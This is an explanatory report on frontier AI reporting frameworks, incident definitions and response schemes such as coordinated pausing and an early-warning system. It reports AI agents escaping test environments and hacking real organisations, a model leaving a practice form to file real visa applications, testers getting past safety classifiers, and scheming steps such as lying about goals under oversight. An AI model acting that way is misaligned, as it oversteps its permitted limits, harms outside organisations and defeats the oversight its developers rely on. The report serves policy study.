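# Reporting Frameworks for Frontier AI: What Developers Disclose to Governments and to Each Other, and How Recipients Respond

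## What a reporting framework does and the terms it uses

A reporting framework for frontier AI is a set of rules or agreements that determines which safety information frontier developers share, who receives it, and how the recipients respond. Frontier developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The recipients are either government bodies, such as regulators and state testing institutes, or peer developers, which are other frontier developers and usually competitors.

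Such frameworks are new. In March 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no significant legislative effort in the United States to set up reporting of AI incidents. By late 2026 the European Union and California had reporting laws in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were weeks from taking effect, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Six large companies had also agreed to exchange some safety information with each other. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites.

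### What developers know and others do not

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, acknowledge that much of this stays inside the company, partly for good reasons such as security and trade secrets. Outsiders cannot simply rebuild the model to find out, because a state-of-the-art system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and if recent trends continue, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than any available to the public.

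Those internal systems are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' analysis, but they have none of these sources for a model that only writes code or runs experiments inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot reliably establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They also describe a circular problem, in which regulators need information to oversee these systems but could compel companies to provide it only through oversight. Other dangerous industries avoid this problem by giving the state access early. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before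 and during testing.

The gap matters more because models change quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in ineffective rules and waiting for proof leaves society exposed. A reporting framework can shorten the wait, though it does not remove the dilemma. Reporting also has to be ongoing, because a sound assessment of one model may be a poor guide to a model released a year later. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the risks of frontier systems keep changing along with their often unpredictable capabilities.

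Competing developers also need the information. According to Bengio and colleagues, separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses. The summer's escapes, which affected several developers within months, also suggest shared weaknesses. When one company finds a flaw in its own model, others therefore have reason to look for it in theirs.

Developers can report only what they notice, and they do not know everything about their own models. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, which raises the question of how well anyone was watching.

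### From finding to decision

A report is one step in a process that begins with a finding, when a developer, an outside tester or a victim learns something about a model. A trigger then makes a report due. The trigger may be an event, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, or a date, as with the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that California requires. It may also be a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Where no law applies, the developer's own judgement is the trigger. The recipient of the report then makes a decision, and finally somebody checks that the decision took effect.

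*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) follows one such chain. Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The White House's new task force on AI then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a senior defence official to design a process for doing so. A day later, three federal agencies published recommended practices for handling such incidents. Those practices are voluntary, so the chain lacks the final step of enforcement.

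A chain can also fail much earlier. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government. According to Fischer and Presta, it then wrote to a general public inbox, so the report hardly had a recipient. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

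What recipients decide to do falls into three kinds of response.

- **Technical:** somebody changes a model or its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The testers found several ways past them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues describe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).
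- **Organisational:** a company changes its procedures or staffing and leaves the model alone. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a developer that learns of a new risk from others' reports and revises its emergency plans, internal audits or customer screening.
- **Policy:** a public body makes a rule, issues an order or opens an inquiry. OpenAI told the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

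The kinds of response differ in who can carry them out. A regulator can demand a better filter, but in practice only the developer can build it. A peer developer can fix its own model right away but has no power over the model the report was about. A report can therefore reach someone who is unable to act on it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* is the clearest attempt to distinguish the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is the industry body through which the largest developers cooperate on safety.

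Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary, it runs in several directions, and it mostly happens before anything has gone wrong. A company might brief a government agency on an unexpected capability, or warn its rivals about a new way of getting round safeguards. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a particular kind of event has taken place. It runs one way, from the company to the authority, and the obligation generally comes from a law. Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead that work, often under time pressure and sometimes with outside investigators. (The phrase is narrower than "response" on its own, which means whatever a recipient does with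 a report.)

The distinction matters because a rule that suits one of these activities can damage another. If a company's remarks in a voluntary forum can trigger a legal duty to report, the company will say less there. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause, since these lead to hasty, unreliable reports. That is a fair point, but in the Australian case the company made the opposite mistake and held everything back until it had finished investigating. An early notice that states what the company does not yet know, followed by a fuller report, would avoid both problems.

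The brief's firmest claim is that an obligation to report does not create the capacity to respond, which applies to governments as much as to companies. An authority needs designated staff and clear procedures, scaled to the reports it expects, before it can act on them.

The Frontier Model Forum presented the same three-way division in May 2026 at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, which drew more than 400 participants. The division of labour is still unsettled. In NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the results, the agency listed both information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for further work. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

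### Plans, incidents and near misses

The content of a report can be a plan or a capability, an incident, or a near miss.

Plans and capabilities are facts about what a developer is doing and what its models can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They include upcoming training runs and evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or assisting weapons work. They also include the facts about internal use that Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose: how long models work without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what share of the company's computing goes to running internal models, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Because there may be no event to prompt such a report, a date or a threshold has to trigger it.

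An incident is an event in which something went wrong. Definitions vary a good deal, and the laws in Europe and the American states have their own, based largely on serious harm. A near miss, in the general sense, is an event that could have caused harm or a loss of control but did not. Near misses are worth reporting because they can expose a weakness before it causes harm.

Whether an event counts as an incident or a near miss depends on the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, and includes both events that did harm and events that could have. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the federal guidance published that October by NIST, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), defines them by control.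 Under that guidance, a control incident is one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of that but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications episode looks like a near miss when judged by harm, since the department processed nothing and its systems were never compromised, but it looks like a full incident when judged by control, because the model left the practice form it was supposed to use and acted on a live government site.

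Whether the law should require reports of near misses is in dispute. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad duties produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, but its worry is real if escapes from test environments run into the hundreds. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, instead recommends making reports of near misses mandatory and covering what models do during training, testing and internal use. GovAI's best evidence is the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. If an attack of that size falls below the threshold, a system that makes all reports below it voluntary leaves out a great deal. Health care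 gives some support to GovAI's view, since CSET found that voluntary reporting there had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. GovAI also recommends trials of a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to those who report early and candidly and so address part of the companies' reluctance.

### Named recipients and publication

A company can publish its findings or report them to a named recipient. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish between telling the affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public, and a company can do one without the others. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

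Published information is available to everyone, including victims, researchers and rivals who belong to no agreement, but also attackers. A detailed account of a safeguard may help someone evade it, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use the same account. They also warn that if a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to speed up. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted outside experts through secure channels. Giving different recipients different parts of the same information is called differential disclosure.

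A named recipient can ask follow-up questions, demand the underlying data and, if it has the authority, order a change. However, outsiders cannot see what the report contained or whether the recipient acted on it. Confidentiality also protects the developer less than it might hope, since a regulator may well object to what it reads. Charnock and colleagues concede this but argue that a developer still benefits if a worrying practice is spotted before it leads to an accident or an enforcement action.

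A full account of any single case covers what the developer reported, what made the report due, who received it, and how fast. It also covers whether the recipient had the power to act, what it decided, whether anyone checked that the decision took effect, and whether other developers learned from it.

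## The 2024 responsible reporting proposal

In 2024 ten researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind proposed a single scheme through which frontier developers would report to governments, to each other and to outside experts. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues start from what the existing records of AI failures leave out. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports at the time. These concerned tangible harms from systems already in use, and Kolt and colleagues wanted reports on anticipated risks, vulnerabilities and near misses as well. (They may be a little unfair to the database here. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that its definition of an incident now includes a "near harm event".)

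The scheme has three goals: awareness of risk, better industry practice, and what Kolt and colleagues call regulatory visibility. Awareness means that developers and officials learn how and when models fail. Visibility means that regulators see enough of the technology to write sensible rules for it. The paper cites early drafts of the EU AI Act as an example of regulators being caught off guard, because the drafts did not address foundation models (large general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses).

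Reporting would improve safety practice in two ways. A developer that learns of a rival's problem can revise its own safety policy, and a developer that expects outsiders to check its claims has a reason to spend more on safety. Outside scrutiny would do the most good at the least careful companies, which are also the least likely to volunteer for it.

### What goes to whom

Kolt and colleagues divide the information into three categories, and the category determines who receives it.

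| Category | What a developer would report | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | How it builds its leading models and what they can do; current and upcoming training runs, including architecture, computing power, data and training objectives; what people use the models for, or soon will | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, its own and outsiders'; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack, weapons development or power-seeking | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
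| Mitigations | Alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as intended), safeguards against misuse and monitoring; security standards, screening of staff and customers, and audits, including cases where these failed or the company did without them | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

The proposal divides information by commercial sensitivity. Companies would tell only officials how they build their models, because those details are trade secrets. They would share risks and the measures against them with everyone in the scheme, because rivals may face the same problems. An incident report, for example, would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Kolt and colleagues would also allow differential disclosure inside government, so that only some agencies receive the details of a dangerous capability.

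The risks category covers more than most later rules do, because it includes near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have them.

The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A new alignment technique is a mitigation that rivals should hear about because it reduces risk, but it is also part of what the model can do, which would restrict it to officials. The paper does not define the boundary between the two categories, though its appendices on cybersecurity and biosecurity list sample items for each.

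The biosecurity appendix has the same problem. Only the government would see the full list of biology papers and datasets that a company trained on, but rivals would learn which material on dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons) the company chose to include or leave out. Results from tests of a model's skill at designing experiments and genetic sequences would go only to the government, while results from tests of whether it can help someone make a dangerous pathogen would also go to rivals. One test may well measure both, and a company could often choose a category that kept a bad result from its rivals.

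None of this affects governments, which receive all three categories. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider it relatively clear what governments should ask for. They recommend quite specific reporting rules, partly because companies' concerns about intellectual property may conflict with the public interest. Anderljung co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible, since a law could specify now what developers must report to governments and leave for later which of that information should also go to rival developers.

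The commercial sensitivity of information is a poor guide to how much harm a leak could do, though. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, sorts information by that potential harm. The public sees the research question, the broad methods and the main findings. Trusted networks, which include other developers and government agencies, also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat. Specific ways to exploit a model go only to those who need them to make a decision, such as the developer or national security officials. This restriction lasts until somebody fixes the flaw or a set period passes, for example 12 months.

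Kolt and colleagues propose sending the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to every participating rival and expert. The Frontier Model Forum's order of disclosure is safer for unfixed flaws, but it also leaves companies more discretion. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little beyond the overall level of risk, so the most worrying results could be the least widely shared.

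### The recipients

A government body needs four qualities to receive these reports. Information security is the ability to protect sensitive material from theft and misuse. Technical competence is the ability to understand a report and draw conclusions from it. Governance capacity means having the resources and legal authority to design and carry out a policy response. Independence means having reasons to act impartially and consistently.

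It is hard to name a body with all four, and Kolt and colleagues call the combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. Their American candidates included the AI Safety Institute, then a new unit of the standards agency NIST, the National Security Council and the Federal Trade Commission. Expertise and authority tend to belong to different bodies. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, favour safety institutes as recipients because they have technical staff and do not compete with the companies. But the American institute's testing of models before release was voluntary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the same split in Canada, which has a body that evaluates models, and the United Arab Emirates, which has a financial supervisor. Either body could handle incident reports, but neither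 country requires reporting.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that reports might go to several agencies, with cyber matters going to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. That would help get reports to people with the right expertise, but someone would still have to look at all the reports together. No reporting duty in the mapping study's twenty jurisdictions requires anyone to combine reports from different developers, so no public body is responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in several companies' models. A government that received reports from every participant could notice this, provided that its agencies compared the reports they received.

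Under a reciprocity rule, developers receive information only if they contribute it. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from taking the benefits without sharing the risks. Participating developers receive only the information on risks, harms and mitigations. In principle, every frontier developer could join, including those that release their models' weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model).

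Independent experts from academia and civil society would receive roughly what the participating developers receive, without having to contribute reports. In return, they would advise governments on what developers should report. Kolt and colleagues want these experts to have deep knowledge of a field where the government lacks expertise, very good information security, and a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be abused. They do not say who would choose or pay the experts.

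### An invented example

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model finds three previously unknown flaws in a file-transfer program that thousands of hospitals use, and it writes working attack code for one of them. The cybersecurity appendix provides a way to sort these facts.

Only the government would receive details of how the company built the model, including the training datasets, hardware, software components and their known weaknesses, cloud providers and data centre locations. The company would also state whether it intends the model for offensive or defensive cyber work. Officials could then judge whether the skill came from deliberate training and how easily a thief might reach the model.

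The government, participating rivals and independent experts would receive the test results, a description of the discovery, and the evidence that the model can turn a flaw into an attack. They would also learn how the company controls access to the model, how it screens staff, and how outside users would reach the model if the company released it.

A diagram in the published version of the paper shows what recipients might do next. Officials could consult specialists in national security or public health, ask the developer for more information, request or carry out further tests, and recommend changes to regulatory standards. An expert in hospital computer systems, for example, could tell officials how bad an attack would be and what else to ask the company. Kolt and colleagues expect rivals to test their own models for the same skill and to tighten their safeguards.

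This list omits the organisation that maintains the file-transfer program, which is best placed to repair the flaws but is not a government body, an AI developer or an independent expert. The appendix would also have the company describe the discovery to its competitors, possibly before a repair exists. A careful company would warn the maintainer first and tell its competitors what the model can do without saying where the flaws are. Kolt and colleagues warn that attackers could intercept reports, and they call for secure channels, but their categories do not separate a report of what a model can do from a usable description of what it found.

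The example also leaves open whether the release goes ahead. Officials could ask for more tests, but the scheme does not require the company to wait for the results.

### Eight obstacles and their remedies

Kolt and colleagues list four obstacles for developers and four for the scheme as a whole. They then describe a voluntary path, in which companies commit to reporting, and a regulatory path, in which reporting becomes part of a law. They do not match every obstacle to a remedy, but most of the pairs are easy to infer.

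| Obstacle | Voluntary path | Regulatory path |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals exploit trade secrets | Differential disclosure | |
| Reports damage a company's reputation | Anonymised reports to rivals and experts | |
| Reports expose a company to legal claims | | Safe harbours |
| Companies will not join unless competitors do | Joint commitments in advance, with refundable bonds | |
| Developers lack the resources to report well | | Government help with disclosures |
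| Reports are wrong or incomplete | Bonds that depend on good faith | Legal penalties and approved auditors |
| Attackers or recipients misuse the information | Limits on which agencies see dangerous details | Funding to protect the information |
| Recipients cannot protect, analyse or act on reports | | Funding for staff and expertise |

The voluntary path does not address liability, developers' resources or the capacity of recipients. Companies can agree to exchange information, but they cannot exempt themselves from lawsuits or hire staff for a government agency. Kolt and colleagues do not spell it out, but the regulatory path also addresses the coordination problem, because a law that binds every developer removes the fear of being the only one to report.

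The bonds are the most original idea on the list. Each company would deposit money before joining and get it back in stages as it took part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues do not say how large the deposit should be, who would hold it or who would judge good faith. It would have to be very large to matter to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. A harder problem is that the worst breach of good faith is withholding information, and the judge would have to discover what a company had left out before refusing to return its money.

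Evidence since 2024 suggests that voluntary promises are not enough on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 50% for its commitment to share information with other companies and governments, because the wording is vague. The company wrote that it would "aim to share" relevant information with authorities if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It would be hard to show that a company had broken such a promise, so a bond would not help unless the promise were more exact.

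A safe harbour addresses only part of the liability problem, namely legal claims over what a company reports. Kolt and colleagues also fear that a duty to disclose test results would lead some developers to test less rigorously. A safe harbour would not prevent this, because a company could still avoid an embarrassing report by never running the test. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their internal governance practices too closely. Rules on which tests to run would address the problem more directly than rules on reporting.

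False or incomplete reports are hard to detect from outside. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since they must publish safety policies that regulators can later hold against them. That seems optimistic, because the published policies help only after somebody has learned from another source that a report was wrong. Giving independent evaluators access to the models is a better check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, has assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI after each company gave it access to its most capable internal models.

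Even an honest report may be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in AI cloud services. Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, developers would need good ways of hearing from users to report much of what goes wrong after release.

### When a report is due

Kolt and colleagues do not settle when reports should be due. They ask whether the deadline should be a fixed number of days before or after release, or should depend on when a model reaches some threshold of capability or risk, which is harder to define. They also ask whether governments should receive reports at a different time from rivals and experts. In the example, the company could comply with the scheme by reporting its hacking model on either the day of the test or the day of release.

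Reporting at release is often too late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Documentation can arrive even later. Pistillo and Stix point out that OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish its system card, which describes the model's risks and tests, until 8 August.

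Pistillo and Stix, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, build on Kolt and colleagues and try to settle when companies should report. They would have companies report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. They compare this to a burglar, who must be able to handle tools before picking a lock and to pick a lock before robbing a vault. For scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, the early steps include reasoning about itself and about how others might constrain it. Later steps include lying about its goals during tests and doing so under strong oversight.

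A company would report each step to a safety institute when its own tests first revealed it, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more strictly as the model came closer to an agreed limit, and would exchange it with foreign institutes that could protect it.

This gives recipients time to prepare, which is the main thing the 2024 scheme lacks. But it depends on companies agreeing on the steps and on which step should trigger the first report. Officials would receive many reports about ordinary abilities if reporting began when a model could reason about itself. Waiting until a model successfully deceived strong oversight might mean no report at all, because the company might not detect the deception.

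Under a simpler rule from Charnock and colleagues, developers would report on models in internal use whenever that use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but reports prompted by changes are more informative, though they rely on the developer to monitor itself. One definition of a significant change, which Charnock and colleagues take from other researchers, is anything that undermines the developer's published argument that its model is safe. For the hacking model, 90 days would be far too long, so timely reporting would depend on the company recognising the change.

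### A small number of developers

Kolt and colleagues propose giving rival developers and experts anonymised versions of damaging reports, while governments that can keep the information confidential would see the names. They admit that readers may be able to infer the developer from the evaluations it ran. The small number of candidates makes this easier. The Frontier Model Forum began its exchange of safety information with six member companies. A member that reads an anonymous report can rule itself out, which leaves five, and a detail about the test or the product may be enough to identify the developer.

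Anonymity can also make a report less useful to its recipients. A rival needs details about the reported model to find out whether its own model has the same weakness, and those details are the most likely to identify the company. A neutral intermediary, a role that Pistillo and Stix give to the safety institutes, could pass questions back and forth without revealing names, but recipients would still have the same few companies to guess from. For a company worried about its reputation, rules on what recipients may do with a report probably offer more protection than removing its name.

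Reciprocity favors companies that already test their models thoroughly. A new developer with a small safety team has little to contribute and so may receive nothing, although it may need warnings the most. If separately developed models share weaknesses, as Bengio and colleagues think they may, the new developer's model could contain a flaw that established companies have already found and fixed. Users of that model would bear the risk without having had a say in whether the company joined.

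The rule still has a purpose, because companies that bear the burden and risk of reporting may stop if others benefit without contributing, and some outsiders could not be trusted with the details. But members could keep the detailed exchange for contributors and still send urgent warnings to any developer whose model might be affected. Kolt and colleagues do not provide for this, nor do they ask governments to pass warnings on to companies outside the scheme.

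The industry has begun to see the limits of sharing information only within a closed group. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It now plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

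Kolt and colleagues also leave reciprocity among participating companies vague. They set no minimum contribution, so a company could submit routine test results and receive its rivals' most serious findings in return.

### No duty to respond

This scheme does not require recipients to do anything. Officials can consult, ask questions, run tests and make recommendations, and rivals can check their own models and improve their safeguards. The four qualities describe only a government body's ability to respond well. An agency with excellent staff and ample legal authority could still read the report on the hacking model and do nothing, without even telling the company that it had read it.

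The remedies have the same gap. On the regulatory path, Kolt and colleagues propose penalties for developers that negligently or deliberately report false information. They also propose funding for governments that lack capacity, but no deadline for a reply and no requirement to explain a decision not to act. This is understandable, since the paper is about getting information shared at all and was written when much of the infrastructure for receiving it did not exist. But it means the scheme could work as designed without making any model safer.

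Ortega (2025) goes further in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposing a regime in which developers must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would investigate the cause and could then require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security procedures, including small companies outside any voluntary exchange. But the regime covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not apply to the unreleased hacking model.

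## Proposals that settle the response in advance

Two other proposals specify what happens after a report arrives. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, in which one developer's failed safety test leads its rivals to stop work on similar models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes an early-warning system, in which a US government office passes each report to the agency best placed to defend against the danger. This system settles who must decide on a response but, unlike coordinated pausing, leaves the choice of measures to them.

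### Coordinated pausing

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the scheme under US competition law and describes five steps.

1. Evaluators test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it (fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model). The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
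3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, work goes into analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The notice to rivals can be short. They need to know only that a model has failed and which of their own models count as similar, because they do not have to weigh the evidence or choose a response. The preset steps apply each time any model fails, so a developer whose own models have never failed might still stop several times a year because of other companies' results.

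Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what binds the developers. Under voluntary pausing, developers make no commitment and face only public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with each other. Each hires a third party to run the tests, tells the others if a model fails, and pauses until it reaches the thresholds. With a mutual auditor, each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. The auditor tests all their frontier models, and when one fails, every developer the auditor notifies must pause. Under pausing requirements, a law or regulation requires developers to pause.

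A mutual auditor has a practical advantage over separate testers because it sees every result and can apply one standard to all of them. But a single false alarm would stop several companies at once, and a blind spot in its tests would affect them all.

### The early-warning system

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and adapted a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. They apply it to dual-use capabilities, which are dangerous but may also have defensive uses. For example, a model that can discover unknown software flaws is useful both to attackers and to companies that want to fix the flaws.

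The people who discover such a capability, called "finders", may work for the developer, an outside evaluator such as METR or a government, or they may be independent researchers. They report to a coordinator, ideally a US government office, and Congress would require developers to do so. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to "defenders", meaning government agencies, AI developers and others such as cloud providers and DNA synthesis companies. One office would therefore receive reports from every developer, which the scheme of Kolt and colleagues did not guarantee.

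O'Brien and colleagues would also have developers report less to this office than Kolt and colleagues would have them report to officials. A report would cover the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because anyone who stole those details could use them to build a competing system. Without them, though, officials might find it harder to judge which other models were about to reach the same ability.

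Each kind of risk has a working group with a tentative lead agency. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security on chemical weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological ones. CISA would lead on cyberattacks and on deception and political manipulation. No existing agency is an obvious lead for models that act autonomously or escape control, so a team in the coordinator's office would handle those. The President and the National Security Council would hear about very large risks, such as a threat of hundreds of deaths.

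A working group first checks that the capability is real and then chooses measures. To help the group decide how urgently to act, O'Brien and colleagues propose a standard modelled on one that CISA uses for software flaws. It would rate a capability on factors such as the possible harm to the public and how easily someone could exploit it, then assign a level of response, from monitoring to acting immediately.

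A government could order tests of other models of similar scale, strengthen the electricity grid's computer systems, or ask DNA companies to improve their screening of orders. The developer could restrict access to the model or pause its development, and a cloud provider could refuse to run it. These measures work only while attackers do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it, so the proposal emphasizes early and confidential reports.

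O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, a small sum compared with the cost of training one frontier model. They also want deadlines for developers' reports and point to a US law that requires companies to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. They do not propose a deadline for the agencies' response, so the official responsible for a report could still delay acting on it.

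### One finding under both schemes

One of the worked examples in the early-warning proposal is a good test of the difference. Partway through a training run, a company discovers that its model has made a leap in its ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. (Anthropic's Mythos Preview later raised a similar problem in reality.)

| | Coordinated pausing | Early-warning system |
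|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stops training the model and stops work on similar ones | Reports to the coordinator, tightens security around the model and limits its deployment |
| Other developers | Stop work on similar models and hold back related research | Carry on, unless the government orders tests or asks for other measures |
| Government | Has no fixed role unless a law requires the pause | CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council; agencies then work with the developer to find and repair flaws |
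| What ends the response | Developers reach the safety thresholds | Agencies have dealt with the major flaws |

In the example, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later and attacks American infrastructure with little effect, because the major flaws have been fixed. Assuming a year's delay favors this outcome. O'Brien and colleagues suppose in their biological example that many more actors could produce an equivalent model within 6 to 12 months, and a competitor of the original developer might need far less time. Power stations and hospitals could easily still be repairing their systems when the next model appeared.

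A pause by competitors would allow more time to fix the flaws. But a pause alone would not fix them, and strict terms might even prevent the government from using the model to look for them. The two schemes therefore complement each other fairly well. An agreement could stop the training and release of similar models while allowing agencies to use the existing one for repairs. O'Brien and colleagues cite Alaga and Schuett when they list pausing among a developer's options.

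If the danger is that a model escapes human control, there may be no outside system to repair, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the developer to handle most of the response by containing the model or shutting it down. Pausing is more useful in this case, because rivals that continue with similar models could run into the same problem.

### Testing, definitions and outsiders

Kolt and colleagues feared that a duty to report would give companies an incentive to test less. That incentive is stronger here, since a failed test could disrupt a company's training schedule as well as damage its reputation. Coordinated pausing reduces the competitive penalty because rivals stop too. But a failure at any company would then set back every developer, so all of them would prefer a lenient auditor. The pausing agreement and the mutual auditor put the tests under outside control, whereas voluntary pausing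 leaves a developer free to avoid them.

To address this problem, O'Brien and colleagues would shield trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, protect whistleblowers, penalise companies that fail to report, and fund government testing. They also identify legal risk as a deterrent. A tester whose model works out classified nuclear information could face prosecution, and in some cases it could be a crime to confirm that a model's design, such as a recipe for a controlled drug, works. They want the coordinator to develop legal protections for companies that share such results.

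It is harder to decide what counts as a failure. Many of the experts interviewed considered current definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague, and some pointed out that a test built for one company's model may not work on another's. Two officials could both rate a danger as "high" when one had ten deaths in mind and the other a thousand. If an outside evaluator and a company disagree about how serious a finding is, nobody has clear authority to settle the matter. To address this, the early-warning proposal recommends that NIST lead work on shared thresholds and a common language for reports. O'Brien and colleagues do not try to improve the tests and assume that others will.

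The early-warning system can tolerate some vagueness because officials can watch a doubtful capability without acting on it, but coordinated pausing requires a definite decision on whether a model has failed a test. O'Brien and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year. If even one in fifty amounted to a failed test, developers would have to stop work on similar models two to twenty times a year, and they would probably press for a much higher threshold. A single threshold also misses gradual change. Several of the experts warned that small gains in capability can add up to a serious risk without any one of them causing alarm.

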